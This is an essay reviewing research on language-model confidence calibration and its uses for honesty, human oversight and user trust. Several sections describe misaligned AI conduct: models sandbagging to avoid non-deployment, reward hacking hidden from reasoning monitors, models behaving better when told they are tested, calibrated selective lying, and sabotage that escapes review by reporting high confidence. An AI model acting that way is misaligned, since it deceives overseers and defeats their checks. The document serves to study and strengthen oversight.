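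Alexander does not name the research. The most likely source is *Representation Engineering*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues, which Alexander discussed in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*. The researchers had a model do the same tasks honestly and dishonestly, found a pattern in its internal activity that separated the two, and used that pattern as a lie detector. Alexander reported in the post that the honesty signal falls whenever the model hallucinates, and concluded that the model is lying at those times.

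One example in that post suggests that a weaker honesty signal during a hallucination might show only that the model was unsure. The model truthfully gave a grade of D−, but the detector showed slight dishonesty at that point. The model had assigned a probability of 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C, which the researchers took as a sign of potential dishonesty. But a detector that responded to divided probabilities, whatever their cause, would have given the same result.

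Later work gives the deception reading little support. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many thousands of features that are easier to interpret. *HalluSAE* (2026) used them to find features that drive hallucinations, and the clearest ones concerned confused entities, shifted numbers and fixation on a particular value. These look more like errors of recall than attempts to deceive. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game where lying helped them win, and models from every family lied. In the models whose features the team could inspect, features automatically labelled as "deception" were rarely active during the lies. Whether a "deception" feature is active is therefore poor evidence of whether a model is lying.

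A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out a parallel in people, whose brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when they endorse both equally. An internal difference between true and false answers therefore doesn't establish that the speaker is aware of it.

Alexander dropped his original title, "Lies, Not Hallucinations", because the model has no better answer to hide. He still claims that a hallucination is a best guess to which the model assigns a low probability, and that claim is enough for the honesty argument. If it is true, the dishonest part of a hallucination is the confidence it conveys, which calibration training could correct. Evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the claim is true of some hallucinations and false of others.

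### Twenty lies in ten thousand answers

The main objection is that calibration training needs answers that someone can label right or wrong. Questions about a model's own conduct, such as whether it deliberately underperformed on a test or why it recommended one plan over another, usually have no such label, so any honesty the model learned on trivia and mathematics would have to carry over to them.

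Wrong labels are worse than missing ones because the model gets the most reward by stating the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. Suppose graders accept 90% of a model's arguments in some field, but only 60% are sound and the graders cannot tell which. The model then gets the most reward by stating 90% confidence in every argument, including those its internal signal marks as flawed. Training would widen the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal estimate, while its measured calibration became perfect.

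Even with perfect labels, a calibrated model could deceive selectively. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence and 9,500 are right. If it replaces 20 of the right answers with lies and still states 95%, its accuracy falls to 94.8%, 0.2 percentage points below its stated confidence. Chance typically moves accuracy over 10,000 such answers by about 0.22 points (the standard error, √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000)), so testers could not distinguish the lies from bad luck. With about 48,000 answers and the same rate of lying, the drop would be about two standard errors. Testers might then notice the drop, but they would not know whether lying or slight overconfidence caused it, or which answers to distrust.

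A model that lies carefully could remove even that trace by also giving 95% confidence to 400 correct answers that it was certain of. Then 9,880 of the 10,400 answers at that level would be right, which is exactly 95%. Twenty lies may be enough to do harm if the model can choose where to tell them, for example about whether a piece of code contains a backdoor.

Some current models already behave differently when they are told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut, and it did so 34% of the time. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. In other tests, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, so smoothly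 that peralice at first suspected a faulty grader. The work took a couple of days and is tentative, but it gives reason to doubt that honesty in an obvious test carries over to ordinary use.

Defenders of calibration can fairly reply that reducing ordinary overconfidence is worthwhile even if doing so doesn't expose deliberate lies, because overconfidence misleads people far more often. But this is an argument for reliability, which companies already have strong reasons to improve.

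### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train honesty more directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. On request, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep that reward and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

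Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that although a model could learn to trick the confession judge too, telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by a trick, so the trick earns more reward. Now suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. A true admission should convince the judge more often than that, because the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, so honesty in the confession earns more reward. In general, training favours honesty when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

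That condition protects less against subtle deception. If the judge almost never catches a false denial, admitting and denying receive nearly the same reward, so training pushes only weakly towards either. Barak and colleagues expect deliberate misconduct to be easier to confess convincingly, because the model can point to what it did. This seems right for a rigged test, but less so for a subtly slanted recommendation.

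The method worked well in an experiment with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

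Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This percentage appears to include cases where the model behaved well in the total, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

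In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues improved the training and compared the model's confessions before and after it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where training seemed to make confessions worse. In this test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but for anyone worried about scheming, the motive is the most important thing for the model to confess.

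Confession training addresses part of the objection to calibration because its judge needs no correct labels, so OpenAI can use it on ordinary training tasks as well as special safety tests. Confessions also cover the model's conduct, which a confidence score leaves out. But they cover only what their designers thought to ask about, and they report misbehaviour after the fact without preventing it. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

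Calibration has a supporting role in honesty. Most of the failed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model can confess only to what it detects, so better self-knowledge should make its confessions more complete. A project that improved discrimination and showed fewer missed confessions would give much stronger evidence of improved honesty than one that reported only a lower calibration error.

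### How a penalty can hide misbehaviour

Training can make a model look more honest while making it less so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, the model used 61% fewer terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task). But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

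If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have seen hacking appear to decline. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

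The result doesn't show that every reward for self-reports leads to concealment. In Google's run, admitting a shortcut could reduce the model's reward, whereas confession training rewards the admission. The calibration reward doesn't penalise accurate admissions of doubt either, but other rewards in the same training can. If people rate confident answers more highly, the model may learn to keep guessing without admitting doubt. Researchers who train stated confidence should therefore check whether expressions of doubt disappear faster than the errors they used to accompany.

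### What a calibration study would have to add

To provide evidence about honesty, a calibration study has to measure a model's internal and stated confidence on the same answers, then give the model a reason to mislead. The experiments on calibration rewards described earlier didn't include such a reason. The game used by DeLeeuw and colleagues could provide one, since it got models from every family to lie. Suppose a model's internal and stated confidence are both 60% under neutral instructions. Researchers could then interpret the effect of the incentive as follows.

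| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60% | Stays at 60% | The model reports honestly despite the incentive |
| Stays at 60% | Rises to 90% | The model misreports its confidence |
| Rises to 90% | Rises to 90% | The incentive changed the estimate itself, or the internal measure is picking up the prompt |

The third result would resemble the loophole that Evans and colleagues saw in rules that require only honesty. A system could satisfy such rules by coming to believe what it has an incentive to say.

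The study should report the gap for each answer as well as the average. In the example with 20 lies, the average gap is tiny, but each lie would have a stated confidence of 95% and, if the internal measure worked, an internal confidence near zero. This comparison could pick out the lies that a calibration score misses. Woodside and Hendrycks set a similar goal for honesty research in 2022, which was to reliably detect when a model's internal representations conflict with its outputs. They also listed the criticisms that existing tools were fragile and that researchers mostly studied lies they had goaded models into telling.

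The internal measure is the weakest part of such a study. Researchers would have to validate it on known lies, after first establishing how the model answers without an incentive to lie, and on honest mistakes, to check that it doesn't simply detect uncertainty. They should also vary the wording of the prompt, since most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single template, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, which might let researchers compare the model's stated reasons, as well as its stated confidence, with what is happening inside it.

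A model might also state accurate confidence only because it has learned that graders prefer it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have developed a test for this kind of motive. They train a model on invented documents that describe what its grader prefers and what another authority, such as its users, prefers, then see which preference it follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce their grader-pleasing result with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. A calibration project could adapt the test by telling the model that its grader prefers bold answers and its users prefer candid ones. If the model's stated confidence rose while its internal confidence stayed the same, it would be overstating its confidence to please the grader.

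## Whether calibrated confidence helps people oversee AI systems

Better calibration could help people supervise a model even if it does little for the model's honesty. Supervisors can use the model's confidence to decide which outputs to check, when to block an action, and when a person should take over. A calibration project improves oversight if it leads supervisors to make better decisions, and a lower calibration error isn't enough to show that it does.

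### Limited checks and costly errors

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong, and its supervisor has time to check 100. Checking 100 tasks at random would find about 10 errors, while checking the 100 with the lowest confidence might find 60. The improvement comes entirely from discrimination, since the supervisor uses only the order of the confidence scores. If a developer rescales the scores without changing their order, the supervisor checks the same 100 tasks and finds the same 60 errors.

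*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves this for every possible cut-off. In one example, rescaling cut a half-billion-parameter model's calibration error on science questions from 50 points to 2. But its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so a supervisor who checked its least confident answers would have done little better than one who checked at random.

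Now suppose the supervisor can check as many tasks as they like, but each check costs $20 and each error that gets through costs $1,000. If a task has a probability p of being right, leaving it unchecked costs (1 − p) × 1,000 on average. A check is worth making when:

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 20, or p < 0.98

The supervisor should therefore check everything below 98% confidence. If the model reports 99% confidence on tasks it gets right 93% of the time, the supervisor skips a $20 check on each task that would have saved $70 on average. Over 200 such tasks, about 14 errors get through and cost $14,000, while checking every task would have cost $4,000. Calibration matters here because the supervisor compares each score with a fixed number.

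This calculation assumes that a check always catches the error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a check saves half as much and the threshold falls to 96%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about deploying AI agents in companies, estimates what happens to the cases that people review, then picks the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target.

A supervisor with good records can correct for poor calibration without any research. If past answers at 99% confidence were right 93% of the time, the supervisor can treat 99% as 93%. But the records don't show which of the answers at 99% are wrong, so the supervisor can't correct for poor discrimination in the same way. A project that improves discrimination is therefore usually more useful for oversight than one that only corrects confidence levels, unless the supervisor has no past results.

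### Sending doubtful cases to people

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists dividing ratings between people and AI as one way to supervise stronger systems. The clearest success with this approach also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had both crowd workers and an AI fact-checker with a search engine judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' responses were accurate. The fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and its answer and confidence came from those ratings.

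The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. When the researchers replaced the AI's answer with the workers' vote on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The 280 sentences selected by confidence were 15% of the total but contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors, or 47%. A random 280 would have contained about 34. The final gain was much smaller than this suggests because the workers were right on only 71.3% of the 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The gain would probably be slightly smaller on new data, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold for being among the best on these same sentences.

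Giving the workers the AI's search results and quotations, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But when they saw its verdict and confidence together, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. The confidence score was useful for choosing which sentences people should judge, but showing it to them next to the verdict was harmful. In a later round, with more practised workers, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made workers less accurate than they were alone.

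Fact-checking is an easy case because a person with a search engine can often settle the question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive conversations and attempted sabotage. Committees of three crowd workers were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees and Claude often failed on different items, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right on 78.0%. Claude's errors overlapped more with a second model's than either model's did with the people's, which is a reason to use people as well as a second AI.

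None of the methods came close to that 78%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever of the person or AI was more accurate alone. As expected from the first checking example, rescaling reduced calibration error across the pooled data but did not reliably make errors easier to find. One rule sent items to people when Gemini's confidence fell below a fitted threshold. It sent only 54 of 3,163 items and captured 15 of the 418 corrections that people could have made.

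The results were worst on the items most relevant to safety. In the three datasets on unsafe plans, deception and sabotage, three routing methods all missed the same roughly 59% of the available human corrections. In the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%. One of the methods, which measured confidence by repeated sampling, failed when a model made the same mistake every time. On unsafe agent plans, it missed 39 cases where a person could have corrected Claude Sonnet, because the model's five answers all agreed.

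A better method may be able to detect mistakes that a model makes consistently. A 9-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all five times to 62% of an earlier set of sabotage items. On the full set, repeated sampling had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a separately trained error predictor. A hindsight method that knew whether the model's other four answers were right scored 0.90, which suggests considerable room for improvement. Detecting consistent mistakes is a better target for safety funding than another rescaling method, although experts might give different results from the crowd workers in this study.

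Handing a case to a person can also change how that person decides. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people act as they would if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. An AI tool estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For about half of the clinicians, it withheld some estimates and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

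The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which estimates to withhold, so the tool hid every wrong estimate, and only about 11% of the hidden estimates were right. A real confidence score is unlikely to separate right estimates from wrong ones this well. The results below cover the decisions for which the tool's estimate was wrong or withheld.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
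|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimates | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. When the AI didn't mention a condition, the clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed in advance that an omission didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the others, but the study was too small to test that difference. A supervisor who receives only the cases an AI agent flags could make the same mistake about problems the agent doesn't mention.

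### Calibrating AI graders and monitors

People can't review most of what AI systems produce, so developers use other models to grade outputs and block harmful ones. Developers can use a grader's confidence to choose which of its verdicts a person should review. A grader's confidence also matters in training, because a wrong grade can teach a model bad behaviour.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta fitted a simple probe to the internal activity of grading models (*Calibrating LLM Judges*, 2025). The probe predicts whether a verdict is right and uses about a tenth of the computing that repeated sampling does. On tasks like those used to fit the probe, a 70-billion-parameter Llama grader's stated confidence had a calibration error of 13 points, compared with 2.5 for the probe. On JudgeBench, a harder test not used to fit the probe, the errors were 14.5 points for stated confidence and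 7.7 for the probe.

The probe did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, an easier test, with an error of 6.7 points compared with 4.5. The researchers attribute this to the graders' high accuracy there, which also distorts comparisons between models. Good calibration on easy cases is therefore little evidence that a grader is well calibrated on hard ones.

Radharapu and colleagues present their work mainly as a way to cut production costs by sending easy cases to cheap models and uncertain ones to people or more expensive models. They also suggest giving uncertain grades less weight in training, which could make it harder for a model to exploit a grader's mistakes. A safety project could test this by measuring how often the trained model exploits its grader.

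Monitors that screen for harmful content have a similar problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the most accurate monitors it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than the best-calibrated one, whose average error was 8.75 points. It also reports how often a monitor is wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is useful for oversight because a person who reviews only doubtful decisions will never see those errors.

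*CorrectGuard* (2026) adds a second model that estimates whether a monitor's decision is right. Across 13 datasets not used in its training, even the best combination had an average calibration error of 20.6 points. Under the cost rule above, that is far too imprecise for a supervisor who needs to tell 93% from 99%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is least dependable when a system meets something new, which is when oversight matters most. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) corrected the confidence of 13 grading models on one kind of task and applied the correction to another. They tested 1,176 such transfers across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. A standard correction fitted on the original task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted to just 16 checked answers from the new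 task.

Most of the graders were small, and each kind of task had only 40 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. But Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit that better models can't remove. Suppose answers rated 80% are right half the time in one new field and always right in another, and the two fields look identical until someone checks the answers. Any corrected figure will be at least 25 points off in one of the fields. No method can guarantee calibration in a new field without either checked answers from that field or an assumption about how it resembles the old one.

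A confidence threshold chosen on one task can fail badly on another. In the study of small models, thresholds meant to keep errors below 20% on science questions gave error rates of 21% to 51% on questions about common misconceptions. Recalibrating on the new task almost fixed the problem for one 12-billion-parameter model but did nothing for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

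Averages over many tasks can hide calibration errors on individual tasks. After Shi and colleagues rescaled the confidence of commercial models on pooled data, the overall calibration error fell to between 4 and 9 points, but the error within individual datasets remained between 14 and 18 because overconfidence on some tasks cancelled out underconfidence on others in the overall figure. A supervisor who oversees one kind of work faces the larger error.

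For most new tasks, the practical solution is to check a few dozen outputs and recalibrate, which takes little work and needs no new research. That won't work where commercial testing also fails, such as for tasks that no person can grade and events too rare or too dangerous to sample.

### Passing on a monitor's warning

In some designs, a monitor estimates the chance that a model's answer is right and sends that estimate to the model, which then tells the user. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) tested whether a small model passes such an estimate on. Llama-3.2-3B answered 500 mathematics problems and received an outside estimate of its chance of being right. When the post-trained version was given an estimate of 25% and told to report it, it reported 25%. When the prompt simply asked how confident it was, it reported 65% on average, and the confidence it reported had almost no correlation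 with the estimate (0.04).

Cataneo attributes the result to training on human preferences, but the evidence is weak. The table of results has no figure for the base model on the conversational question, and with a different prompt the base model reported 90% after being given an estimate of 27%. The experiment also gave low, medium and high estimates for every problem, whether or not the answer was right, so it tested whether the model repeats a number, and ignoring an arbitrary number isn't always a mistake. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason to show a monitor's estimate directly to the user instead of relying on the monitored model to pass it on.

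### Bengio's proposal for an AI that estimates harm

An ambitious plan to use calibrated probabilities for oversight comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm and block it if that probability is too high.

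Its core is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor is supposed to be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals and doesn't choose its answers for their effects. Two features of the design are meant to ensure this. First, the training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular person said, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Second, training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answer.

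LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether a series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The full rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, p, with the probability if it stays silent, p₀. It blocks the answer when:

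ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

A threshold α of 2.3 allows roughly a tenfold increase in a small risk, so an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about the same as one from 1% to 9%.

Like the cost rule, the guardrail depends on calibration because it compares each estimate with a fixed threshold. If an answer raises the true risk from 0.01% to 0.5% but the Predictor estimates 0.05%, the guardrail lets the answer through, even if the Predictor ranks all answers correctly by danger. Confirming such small probabilities would also take thousands of trials, which nobody can run for catastrophes.

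So far, the evidence consists of simulations and proofs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested early versions of the guardrail in a simple game in which an agent's choices could kill it. With a strict threshold, a guardrail that averaged over possible theories of the game prevented all deaths, but with looser thresholds the agent often died. Even a guardrail given the true theory did badly when it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 20 times has an 88% chance of dying. Perfect calibration is therefore not enough if the threshold is set without considering how often the agent will act.

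The simulations also included a more cautious guardrail based on the worst plausible theory. At its less cautious settings, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. A guardrail needs accurate estimates for dangerous actions in particular, and good calibration on average doesn't guarantee them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different fear, that training might produce a Predictor that hides danger. Their main theorem is:

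probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a Predictor could cause serious harm only by consistently underestimating danger across many questions. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. These are plausibility arguments, and the paper does not measure R or C in a real system.

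The theorem also leaves out much of what a working guardrail would need. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or users who craft questions to fool the Predictor. Its standard of safety is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the guarantee doesn't help with hazards the data don't reveal. The paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but provides no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor's internal workings might contain beliefs it can't express as statements.

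LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), it has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. A small grant would add little to that effort, but it could pay for an independent test of whether any model's estimates of harm are calibrated, beginning with minor harms common enough for testers to count.

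### When the overseen system controls the signal

All these uses of confidence depend on the supervised system not manipulating the signal. Jain and colleagues raise this problem for AI raters, which might learn to scheme and sabotage the ratings. Selective checking is especially vulnerable because a deceptive model can avoid scrutiny by reporting high confidence.

Suppose the agent in the first example sabotages 20 of its 1,000 tasks and reports 99% confidence in each of them. Checking the 100 least confident tasks finds six times as many honest mistakes as checking 100 at random, but it will find none of the sabotage. A supervisor who checked 100 random tasks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one sabotaged task.

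A supervisor can combine the two methods. Checking the 70 tasks with the lowest confidence and a random 30 of the rest would give a 48% chance of finding at least one case of sabotage, but would miss some honest mistakes. The supervisor could also take confidence from a separate monitor or from a probe of the agent's internal activity, which would be harder for the agent to control. But a monitor built from the same model might have the same goals, and a probe fitted to honest mistakes might not detect deliberate ones. Researchers who propose a confidence signal for oversight should test it on a model with a reason to hide its errors, and compare how many errors it finds with how many random checks would find.

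## Effects on user trust and commercial adoption

Most people who rely on a language model have no set budget for checking its answers. They decide whether to believe each answer, and over months they come to give the system more work or less. When a better-calibrated model expresses doubt, people should be more likely to check that answer, but a record of dependable confidence may lead them to delegate more tasks and check fewer of the results.

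Suppose an office worker gets 100 answers a week from a model that is wrong 20% of the time. She checks 30 of them, and checking an answer always reveals any error in it.

| Situation | Answers | Wrong | Checked | Errors found | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative confidence | 100 | 20 | 30 at random | 6 | 14 |
| Informative confidence, same use | 100 | 20 | 30 least confident | 15 | 5 |
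| Triple the use, same share checked | 300 | 60 | 90 least confident | 45 | 15 |
| Triple the use, same number checked | 300 | 60 | 30 least confident | 20 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how better confidence scores could lead her to act on more errors in total. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much more work people delegate, and nearly all the experiments so far cover only single answers.

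### How people respond to doubt about one answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to users. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants' estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so those explanations conveyed little of the information in the internal probabilities.

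A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted explanations with "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the effect of an accurate hedge.

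When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

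An AI's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look up the answer themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

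| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person expressions of doubt recovered most of the accuracy that people had lost by having access to the AI, but they were also the only wording that significantly reduced people's desire to use the system. The effect of impersonal wording on accuracy was not statistically significant. A company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction alone might well pick the impersonal form, even though it protects users less. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, nevertheless recommends the first-person form and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

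The experiment is weak evidence that calibration itself helps users, because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so right answers were hedged as often as wrong ones. The hedges improved accuracy because general caution helps when a system is wrong half the time. If the system had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

Hedging on right answers can lead people to reject many of them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed only on wrong answers cut people's acceptance of those answers from 59% to 34% and barely affected their acceptance of right ones. In a more realistic version, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong answers. People accepted hedged wrong answers 16 points less often, which could be due to chance, but their acceptance of hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%. At these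 rates, 100 hedges would prevent about 11 mistaken acceptances and cause people to reject about as many right answers. Whether hedges help therefore depends on discrimination, meaning how well they separate wrong answers from right ones, which is also what matters to a supervisor choosing what to check.

Wording adds another source of error. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it opened with different phrases. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". A model with perfectly calibrated numerical confidence could still mislead people if it used the last two phrases interchangeably.

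Showing users that an AI is uncertain does not always lead them to check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in an answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Marks on the relationships described in the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which is reasonable only if the marks are reliable.

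### What people learn from a track record

People can correct for a badly calibrated system if they soon find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence alone whether its answer was correct, and told them the result after each of 50 rounds. People working with an overconfident AI were right in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. Those working with an AI whose confidence was not skewed in either direction went from 62% to 86%, so by the end the overconfidence no longer made people's judgments less accurate.

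The researchers modelled how a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a personal estimate v that the AI is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the stated number. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Participants started with an average b of about 0.60 and an average w of about 0.69, so they read 50% confidence as 65% and 10% as 29%. After each round, they adjusted both values in proportion to how much the result surprised them. A person can correct for steady overconfidence by lowering b, but no values of b and w can separate right answers from wrong ones if the AI gives both the same confidence. In this experiment, the AI's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

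Participants found learning harder when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

People may not notice that an AI system is always wrong unless they get feedback on its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered hard reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an advisor and then answered again. The researchers instructed some AI advisors to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed helpful advisors 38% of the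 time and unhelpful ones 48%.

Trust was high from the first conversation, rather than growing as the helpful advisors proved themselves, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one of the experiments, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human ones 65%. This matters for calibration because a dependable record may do more to preserve trust than to create it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) supports this reading, since as few as five miscalibrated answers, especially confident wrong ones, lowered people's trust over many later interactions.

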